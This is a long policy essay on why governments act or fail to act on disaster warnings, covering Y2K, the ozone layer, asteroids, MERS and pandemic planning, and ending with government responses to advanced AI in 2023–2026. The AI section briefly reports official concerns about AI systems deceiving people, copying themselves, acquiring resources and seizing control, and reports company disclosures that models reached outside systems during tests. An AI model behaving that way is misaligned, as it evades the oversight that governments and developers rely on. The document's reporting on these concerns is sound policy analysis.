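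The 2009 swine flu pandemic was much milder than governments had feared. British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths that July, and the final count was 457. The country spent about £1.2 billion preparing for and responding to the pandemic, partly on vaccine it did not need. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. An official British review found the response proportionate but recommended that future vaccine contracts include break clauses.

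Break clauses and stored vaccine let a government pay for the first step of a response without committing to the rest. A false alarm then costs less, so the government can justify responding to weaker warnings.

### What people think they would have foreseen

After a disaster, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) describes the first of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiments on it. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some read only the description. Each of the others also read that one of four possible outcomes had happened, which for most of them was untrue. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

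Students who had not read an outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkhas in Nepal a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons across four events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

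In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they had not. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students had to guess the answers of others who had not known the outcome, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. A public inquiry faces a similar task, because it has to work out how a danger looked to officials before it struck.

Attempts to replicate this effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three. One repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderate effect. The other two, including a preregistered study from 2025, did not replicate the original finding.

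If the original figures are about right, hindsight could make a one-in-three danger look more likely than not. It could not make a remote danger look certain, and very few of Fischhoff's students thought any outcome had been inevitable. An inquiry can also limit the effect of hindsight by relying on documents written before the disaster, as Hallett and the 22 July Commission often did, but hindsight can still influence which documents it selects. For example, the August 2001 article on bin Laden stands out now, but President Bush received dozens of others that year.

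Fischhoff thought it unfair to condemn people for errors in "fallible systems" without admitting that the systems were fallible and trying to improve them. He also thought that people who believe a disaster was obvious beforehand will learn little from it.

### Who foresaw the British banking crisis

One way around the selection problem is to read everything that people wrote before a disaster, including the parts that turned out to be irrelevant. Hindmoor and McConnell (2014), in *Who saw it coming?*, did this for the British banking crisis. They went through the following material from the years before the run on Northern Rock:

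- the Chancellor's speeches, parliamentary questions and the reports of the House of Commons Treasury committee
- the Bank of England's stability reports and its officials' speeches, as well as reports by the Financial Services Authority
- editorials in The Times and the Financial Times
- banks' annual reports and accounts, credit ratings and share prices
- the work of academic economists.

They found that few people inside or outside government had recognised serious weaknesses in the financial system. If the danger had been common knowledge, investors would have had good reason to sell bank shares, and opposition politicians to embarrass ministers. This is strong evidence against the claim that everyone knew about the danger but nobody acted on it.

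The evidence is limited because most of these sources were public. A regulator who doubts a bank has good reason to keep quiet, since a public warning could start a run. The sources would therefore miss private worries, such as those the Financial Times later attributed to unnamed regulators. The officials were not necessarily blameless, either. Hindmoor and McConnell think that faith in markets, and in the power of securitisation to reduce risk, kept regulators and commentators from seeing the danger. If so, the officials failed to foresee the problem, and better follow-up of existing warnings would not have corrected that.

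### Why averting every catastrophe can be a mistake

Even a government that knew every probability and cost might be right to leave some dangers alone. Under the usual test, it should pay for any project whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this test can fail when projects are large compared with the economy. Paying for one project leaves the country poorer, so paying for the next is a greater sacrifice.

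In the simplest example, a country faces two catastrophes, each of which will halve its future consumption. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption, now and later, to avert either one. Averting either costs 35%, so each is worth averting on its own. But people would give up only 60% to avert both. Once they have given up 40% to avert the first, averting the second is worth at most another 20 points of the remaining 60, or a third of what they have left. That is less than the 35% it costs, so the country should avert one catastrophe and live with the risk of the other.

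Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avert a catastrophe, and *t* the share that averting it costs. A further number, *η*, measures how much more a sacrifice hurts as people get poorer. The benefit is *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1 and the cost is *K* = (1 − *t*)^(1−*η*) − 1. When *η* is 2, these simplify to *w*/(1 − *w*) and *t*/(1 − *t*). The government should choose the group of projects with the highest value of

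(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s).

Doing nothing scores 1. Suppose there are three catastrophes, one large and two smaller. Averting the large one is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5. Averting each smaller one is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth, so *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
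|---|---|---|
| One smaller | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| The large one | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 2.6 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

The best choice is to avert the two smaller catastrophes and leave the largest. A government that started with the worst danger and worked down its list, as a risk register might encourage, would miss this option.

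Small projects can add up to the same problem. If each of many dangers is worth 2% of consumption to avert and costs 1.5%, a country with an *η* of 2 should avert only 17 of them, which would take about 23% of its consumption.

This reasoning does little to justify governments' neglect of pandemics. When Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to rough estimates for seven dangers, they found that society should avert only some of them, and that the choice depended heavily on *η*. With an *η* of 2, society should not avert a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With an *η* of 4, it should avert a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Averting a "mega-virus" was worthwhile at every value they tried. They stress that the estimates are speculative.

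Most real preparations also cost too little for the problem to arise. Britain's 2026 pandemic strategy costs about £1 billion, a few hundredths of one per cent of annual national income. Martin and Pindyck accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for spending on that scale, as long as the total for all such projects stays modest.

### Which failures the defence covers

Not acting on a warning is easiest to defend when the warning is vague and the response is expensive. The regulators who let Northern Rock grow in 2004 and the officials who did not tighten airport checks in the summer of 2001 were roughly in that position. But asking FBI field offices whether they had any sign of an attack within the United States would have taken very little effort, so the failure to ask is much harder to defend.

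Reasonable inaction explains only part of the British record on pandemics. When the government moved staff to prepare for a no-deal exit from the European Union, it was choosing between two emergencies, and only the exit had a date. Ministers could also have decided that more protection against a pandemic was not worth the money. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, a measure pays for itself only if it would avert a loss of more than about 33 times its yearly cost, and some measures may have failed that test. But the auditors found no record of such a decision.

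A government's failure to act is hardest to defend when the measure is cheap and already approved. Norwegian ministers had weighed the danger before they decided to close Grubbegata, so doubts about whether terrorists would attack cannot justify leaving the street open for almost seven years. The same reasoning applies to the three ideas that British ministers agreed to pursue after Exercise Cygnus. After the 2004 banking exercise, the authorities could have drafted a law for insolvent banks without predicting a crisis or taking money from healthy banks. In such cases, even a 1% chance of disaster could have justified the work.

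Uncertainty also does not excuse false reassurance, such as the supposed national plan for SARS, because a minister who believed in the plan could not have made an informed decision to accept the risk.

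## Warnings on which governments did act

Some failures to act are hard to excuse, but studying failures alone cannot show what caused them. Governments divide responsibility for almost everything, including dangers they handle well, so the fact that several bodies shared responsibility in many of the cases so far does not show that sharing it caused the failures.

Studying only failures can't show whether failure is more common when responsibility is shared. Suppose a researcher finds shared responsibility in 18 of 20 failures, then looks at 80 successes. If 72 of the successes also had it, the failure rate is 20% with shared responsibility (18 out of 90) and 20% without it (2 out of 10), so it doesn't help explain the failures. If only 24 of the successes had it, the failure rate is 43% with shared responsibility (18 out of 42) and 3% without it (2 out of 58).

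Governments did act on warnings about the Year 2000 computer problem, the ozone layer, asteroids and, in South Korea, new infectious diseases. To compare these cases with the failures, it helps to ask how much action cost, whether there was a deadline, who was responsible, who opposed action, and whether a disaster had already happened.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, and the habit lasted into the 1990s. A computer that read 00 as 1900 could reject a valid credit card or treat fresh food as almost a century out of date. Engineers feared that many machines would fail at once on 1 January 2000.

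The American government was slow to start preparing its computers for the year 2000, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. A House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996 and later issued report cards on agencies. From May 1997 the major agencies had to report progress every quarter. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to oversee the work and told the head of each agency to give it the highest priority. The share of the agencies' most important systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. Officials compiled these figures themselves, but they knew that the date change would soon show whether the figures were accurate.

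Agencies also got the people and money they needed. They could rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay and offer up to 25% extra to employees likely to leave. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. It also limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness, because fear of lawsuits had kept them from sharing what they knew. The Commerce Department put the total American cost at $100 billion, or $365 per citizen, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999).

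Hundreds of faults appeared after New Year, but engineers fixed most of them quickly and none caused serious disruption. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

The economist John Quiggin comes close to that view in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but argues that most of the money was wasted because organisations could have fixed everything else if it broke. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries did little or nothing, yet none of them had serious trouble. One consultancy had expected 35% of the failures to come during 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year. Quiggin therefore sees little reason to have expected such failures in 2000.

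The software engineer Martyn Thomas disagrees. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) lists faults that engineers found in time. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward as a test, for example, the reactor shut down. Some faults escaped the checks and did harm. A British hospital system miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results.

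Thomas also explains that countries that started late did well because suppliers had already corrected many of their products and new software tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country uses.

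Tests at the food company Kraft partly support both sides. Engineers checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and three of those had a fault. That is very few, but Kraft considered all its controllers critical to safety and quality, and it could not have known which three were faulty without checking.

Experts certainly overestimated part of the Y2K danger. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that forecasters in late 1998 expected 2–3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Tests a year later suggested the figure was 0.001%. The committee still judged that the spending was justified, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999.

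Thomas had run Year 2000 services for the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had published sceptical articles before 1 January 2000, so each had a reputation to defend. Neither could cite a proper official comparison of costs and benefits because, according to Quiggin, nobody made one. The repairs probably prevented some serious failures, but many organisations paid for checks they did not need.

Whether or not the spending was wise, it shows that governments can prepare on a large scale before a disaster has happened. Quiggin attributes this to officials' wish to avoid blame. An official who skipped the repairs gained little if all went well and risked a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing broke. An official in 1998 also knew when failures might occur and would probably still be in the job then, whereas an official preparing for a pandemic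 will probably have left before one comes.

The same agencies also had to deal with computer security. In Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000), the chief information officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency called it a "much harder problem to manage" because nobody knew who would attack or when.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. Many American consumers stopped buying the sprays, and the United States then banned most of them. But other uses of CFCs grew, and by the mid-1980s this growth had more than made up for the decline in American sprays.

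*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, responded to the threat of regulation. In the 1970s the company opposed regulation, warning that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. DuPont explained in a 1986 statement that it had expected any damage to be gradual, leaving time for more research. In the early 1980s new estimates put the likely loss of ozone at 2–4%, far below earlier estimates. Political pressure eased, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

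Governments first responded together in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring much faster than anyone had predicted. Scientists did not yet agree on whether CFCs were responsible, but the image of a hole in the sky alarmed the public. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a "political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

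DuPont changed its position in 1986. Its scientists had calculated that growing production would seriously deplete the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules unless the industry moved first. The company also stood to profit from substitutes. Ordinary CFCs made little money, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could produce them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs remained freely available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It also wanted international rules, because the American ban on sprays had left its European rivals free to keep selling.

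In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000. Strong evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying the ozone layer came almost immediately after. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries. Falkner (2005) describes the 1987 agreement as only a partial solution, which later developments transformed. Governments had therefore begun with a limited measure that they could tighten, before they had full proof or a complete remedy.

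The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers unless it could show that it was keeping to the treaty's limits. The bans also made it hard for a company to escape the rules by moving its factory to such a country. Duncan Brack, who studied these provisions, found that negotiators later disagreed about their main purpose. Some said it was to bring more countries in, and others said it was to stop factories from moving.

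The American government had a strong reason of its own to support the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the expected benefits for Americans were so large that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. Officials expected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to cost the United States far more than it would gain, and the country never ratified it. Scientists had identified both global dangers in advance, so good science alone does not explain why the United States ratified only one of the treaties.

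The ozone layer is now recovering. The United Nations weather agency ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). Its greatest ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather affects the hole's size each year, so the longer trend matters more than one year's figures.

### Asteroid detection

An asteroid at least 1 km wide could do worldwide damage, but one hits Earth only about once in several hundred thousand years, so no politician could expect to face such an impact. Governments still paid to search for these asteroids, partly because the search was cheap and hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it.

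Astronomers had already proposed a survey of near-Earth asteroids when fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA told Congress that it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide within ten years. It reached the target two or three years late.

In 2005 Congress set a harder target: finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. An asteroid that size could devastate a region. NASA had found only about 40% by the deadline, and the share was still below half in 2025. NASA had responsibility and a legal deadline for both targets, but the second required much better telescopes. Its inspector general reported in 2014 that the budget for the work had been only $4 million in 2009.

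Funding rose to about $40 million by 2014. In February 2013, after the increase had begun, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Flying glass and other effects of the blast injured around 1,500 people. The explosion probably helped raise the budget further, although neither target would have required NASA to look for an object that small.

NASA has also tested a defence. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes, when the team had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The test showed that a spacecraft can move an asteroid of that size, but the method depends on finding a dangerous asteroid years before it would hit Earth.

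The next large step in finding asteroids is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA has committed to launching by June 2028 at a cost of about $1.2 billion. In 2022 the White House proposed a deep cut to its funding, which contributed to a delay of about two years. For 2024 NASA requested around $250 million for planetary defence as a whole, more than sixty times the 2009 search budget. Asteroid detection is a partial success. The legal deadline did not guarantee funding, but it let astronomers and members of Congress point to a shortfall.

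### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East. The virus spread through crowded hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. Officials put almost 17,000 people in quarantine. At first they refused to name the affected hospitals, so patients could not avoid them, and the public severely criticised the government.

Legislators changed the infectious disease law the same year to let health officials trace a patient's contacts through phone locations and card payments, and to require them to tell the public where patients had been. The government hired more disease investigators and raised the head of its disease control agency to the rank of vice-minister. In 2016 it created a fast procedure for approving tests in an emergency. In December 2019 the agency rehearsed its response to an outbreak in which a family developed an unknown form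 of pneumonia after a trip to China.

South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later officials met test manufacturers, promised them quick approval, and approved the first kit on 4 February. By mid-March laboratories had tested more than 250,000 people. At that point Britain could run only a few thousand tests a day.

South Korea recorded about 900 deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, while Britain, with a population less than a third larger, recorded more than 70,000. South Korea's preparations cannot explain the whole difference. Japan also had few deaths that year, although it had never had a MERS outbreak and tested far fewer people. Widespread mask wearing probably helped both countries.

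The reforms also had gaps. When a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu in February 2020, hospitals ran short of beds and some patients died at home while waiting for one. The tracing law also reduced patients' privacy, since officials published such detailed accounts of their movements that neighbours could sometimes identify them. South Korea was fortunate that the next pandemic resembled the outbreak it had prepared for, whereas Britain had prepared for influenza.

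### Research on focusing events

MERS is a clear example of a focusing event. The political scientist John Kingdon made the idea well known in 1984, in a book based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon found that a disaster rarely changes policy on its own. Change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, somebody already has a workable solution and the political mood is favourable. Kingdon called these moments policy windows. They are usually short, so people with a proposal ready have a large advantage.

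The ozone treaty fits this account well. By the late 1970s chemists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs, and by 1980 American regulators had proposed wider limits. The discovery of the ozone hole gave both the substitutes and the limits a new chance of being adopted.

Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in a 1997 book. His definition also requires that the event be fairly rare and that officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. The effect of such events depended heavily on who was ready to use them. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and congressional debate then dealt mostly with relief. The Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 helped end more than a decade of deadlock over oil pollution law, and Congress passed a new Act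 the following year.

Birkland later warned that a report on the lessons of a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned them. Officials often have to produce such reports quickly to show that they are responding. Birkland used Clarke's term "fantasy documents" for some of these reports.

Famous examples make focusing events look more powerful than they usually are. In 2021 Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy in 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe disasters generally did not improve their policies more than other countries did. The study measured policy using governments' own progress reports, which may be unreliable, and some laws take longer than eight years. Still, the result is consistent with the American county data, in which disaster damage had no detectable effect on preparedness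 spending.

Attention fades even among people who have been in danger themselves. In a 2014 study of flood insurance across the United States, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of policies in flooded communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily and returned to its earlier level within about nine years. If government attention fades at a similar rate, a reform has to be in law or in a permanent budget well before then. South Korea changed its law within months, and the law was still in force when the next coronavirus arrived less than five years later.

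### The successes and failures compared

| Case | Cost of action | Deadline | Responsible body | Opposition | Earlier disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes** | | | | | |
| Year 2000 problem, United States | Very high | Fixed by the calendar | Agency heads, under a president's council | Little | Only small failures |
| Ozone layer | Moderate | Set by treaty | Each member government | Strong until 1986 | Ozone hole, with no immediate deaths |
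| Asteroid detection | Low | Set for NASA; both missed | NASA | Almost none | Comet impact on Jupiter |
| South Korea after MERS | Moderate | None | Disease control agency | Little | MERS, at home |
| **Failures** | | | | | |
| British pandemic plans after Cygnus | Moderate | Internal; missed | Unclear for wider effects | Little | Mild pandemic in 2009 |
| British law for insolvent banks before Northern Rock | Low | None | Three bodies | None recorded | None recent |
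| American mortgage rules before 2007 | Low for government, higher for lenders | None | Federal Reserve | Lenders, and officials' own doubts | None comparable |
| American aviation security before 9/11 | Moderate | None | Federal Aviation Administration | Hardly tested | Bombings, but no suicide hijacking |
| Closing a street in Oslo | Low | None | Several bodies | The city, for a time | Attacks abroad |

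Neither cost nor opposition explains which warnings governments acted on. The Year 2000 repairs were by far the most expensive item in the table, while a banking law or a street closure would have cost very little. The ozone treaty succeeded after years of resistance from industry, while British officials failed to draft a banking law that nobody had yet opposed. Making a particular person or organization clearly responsible seems to help, because every success had one. But the Federal Reserve and the Federal Aviation Administration also had clear legal duties, and they are among the failures.

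The successes differ most in what kept officials working after the first decision. In three cases it was a date that outsiders could hold them to, and in South Korea it was the memory of a recent outbreak at home. The British pandemic board also had a deadline, but it was internal, so hardly anyone outside government could notice when it passed. Congress could see that NASA had missed its deadline because that deadline was public.

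This pattern is weak evidence. The nine cases are well known because of how they ended, and many of the entries are matters of judgement. If the 2009 influenza pandemic counts as a recent disaster at home, for instance, Britain had one too, and the pattern no longer holds. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can also easily find some difference between four cases and five others.

A better test would start with every danger in an old risk register, including those that never led to a disaster. One group of researchers would use documents from the time to answer the five questions, without knowing what happened next, and a second group would record what the government did.

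## What governments have acknowledged and done about advanced AI

All nine of those cases are over. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, has not caused a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether it will. Governments have described the danger in official documents since 2023, so it is already possible to check how far they have moved from acknowledgement to action.

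### Official statements about the danger

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" if people misused them or failed to keep them under control. They promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

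At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement that severe risks could come from systems able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

Later summits paid less attention to safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which Britain said did not deal adequately with national security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a general shift in international meetings towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as more capable models renewed concern about the risks.

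American policy has changed direction twice. President Biden's order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months before the announcement, and that its officials' stance then changed remarkably. In June Trump signed a new order acknowledging that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". This wording is much milder than "catastrophic harm", and most of the order is about computer security.

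British officials put AI in the National Risk Register in 2023, but as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country. In 2025 they moved such problems into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. This classification suits effects that build up slowly, such as disinformation, but officials write reasonable worst-case scenarios for sudden emergencies, not chronic risks. A health planner can check whether there are enough hospital beds for the patients in the influenza scenario, but an official responsible for AI has no equivalent figure to plan against.

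Chinese official documents include some of the most direct descriptions of humans losing control of AI. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a framework that described the risk that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework is guidance, not law, and a standards committee has less authority than China's cabinet, the State Council. But the country's general emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also covers AI incidents.

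### What experts have told governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the main scientific assessment that governments have jointly supported. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but not this one.

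The governments that backed the report did not adopt its findings. The experts wrote it independently and are responsible for its contents. The same is true of the RAND assessment of catastrophic risks that the American government commissioned. A minister can receive an expert report without accepting anything in it, so the Bletchley Declaration is better evidence of what governments acknowledge.

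The experts reported wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

### How far each government has got

The table lists the later steps for four governments. The British entries on law and emergency planning describe the position at the end of 2025.

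| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Three departments for model reviews; a White House task force since October 2026 | AI Security Institute for testing | European Commission's AI Office | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration |
| Legal powers | No federal law specific to the most powerful models; export controls on two models in June 2026 | Promised in 2024; no bill | Binding duties since August 2025 | Binding rules for AI services open to the public |
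| Tests of models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Companies must test their own models | Official assessment of many public services |
| Emergency plan | No public plan for an AI system out of control | No public plan apparent | Companies must report serious incidents | AI incidents in the national plan |

The entries for testing describe different kinds of tests. For example, a Chinese assessment of whether a chatbot produces forbidden political content gives little information about whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power station.

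### The American review of new models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a pre-release review of powerful models.

The NSA's director uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Hospitals, banks and utilities might use the time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

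All of this is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days for the review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut to 30 days the AI industry's "latest victory".

Even if every company cooperated, the order would also be limited by its use of hacking ability alone to decide which models are covered. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review even if it could help design a dangerous virus or was unusually good at deceiving its operators. Officials may examine such models under other arrangements, but the June order does not require it. British officials similarly focused on one threat when they built their pandemic plans around influenza.

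The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, and in this respect did better than the British board that followed up Exercise Cygnus. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the contents, who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

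The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because they could show an attacker what to look for. It has less apparent reason to hide the rules on who takes part and what happens after a model fails. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials are carrying out reviews as planned.

### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order for voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company turned both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday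 it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos came back in a more limited form, with added safeguards, according to Axios (*3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

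This fully counted as action because it changed what a company could do with a product already on the market. It also showed that the United States could act within days without a new law. The British authorities had no comparable option when Northern Rock failed.

But export controls are an awkward tool for AI safety. They govern which people and countries may receive a technology, and the order barred only foreigners from using the models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to shut the models down completely. A company that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. Such an order would also do little about a dangerous model that a company ran only on its own premises with American staff.

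The government has not published the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies on Anthropic's account that the legal basis was "national security authorities". Just Security called on Commerce to explain the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. It argues that Commerce may have no alternative to one-off private orders unless the government considers broader safety rules.

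A single order can still make a voluntary system more effective. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main products for 18 days has a strong reason to offer its next model for review. Conner's headline calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the government has more influence than the June order suggests, but companies cannot know the standard they have to meet, and the next administration could drop the system without asking Congress.

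### Promises from six companies

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models do what their developers intend. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies must also monitor biological and chemical dangers, so the accord is broader than the June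 order.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense.

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a new Super Intelligence Force. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had 120 days to answer the government's main questions about AI, which gives it until mid-February 2027 if counted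 from that meeting.

The task force also told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it agreed on dates with the six signatories, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
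|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

These dates are public, so journalists and members of Congress can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But hiring an auditor is easier than passing an audit, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits. The accord also sets no common minimum standard for models, so each company will write its own.

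Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, thinks self-regulation can work if the government takes part. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that safety, security and public trust require collaboration with the government and others. The task force gives the government a way to take part, but so far embarrassment is its only published sanction for missing a deadline.

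### The proposals before Congress

Congress had not passed a law on the most powerful models by 5 December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

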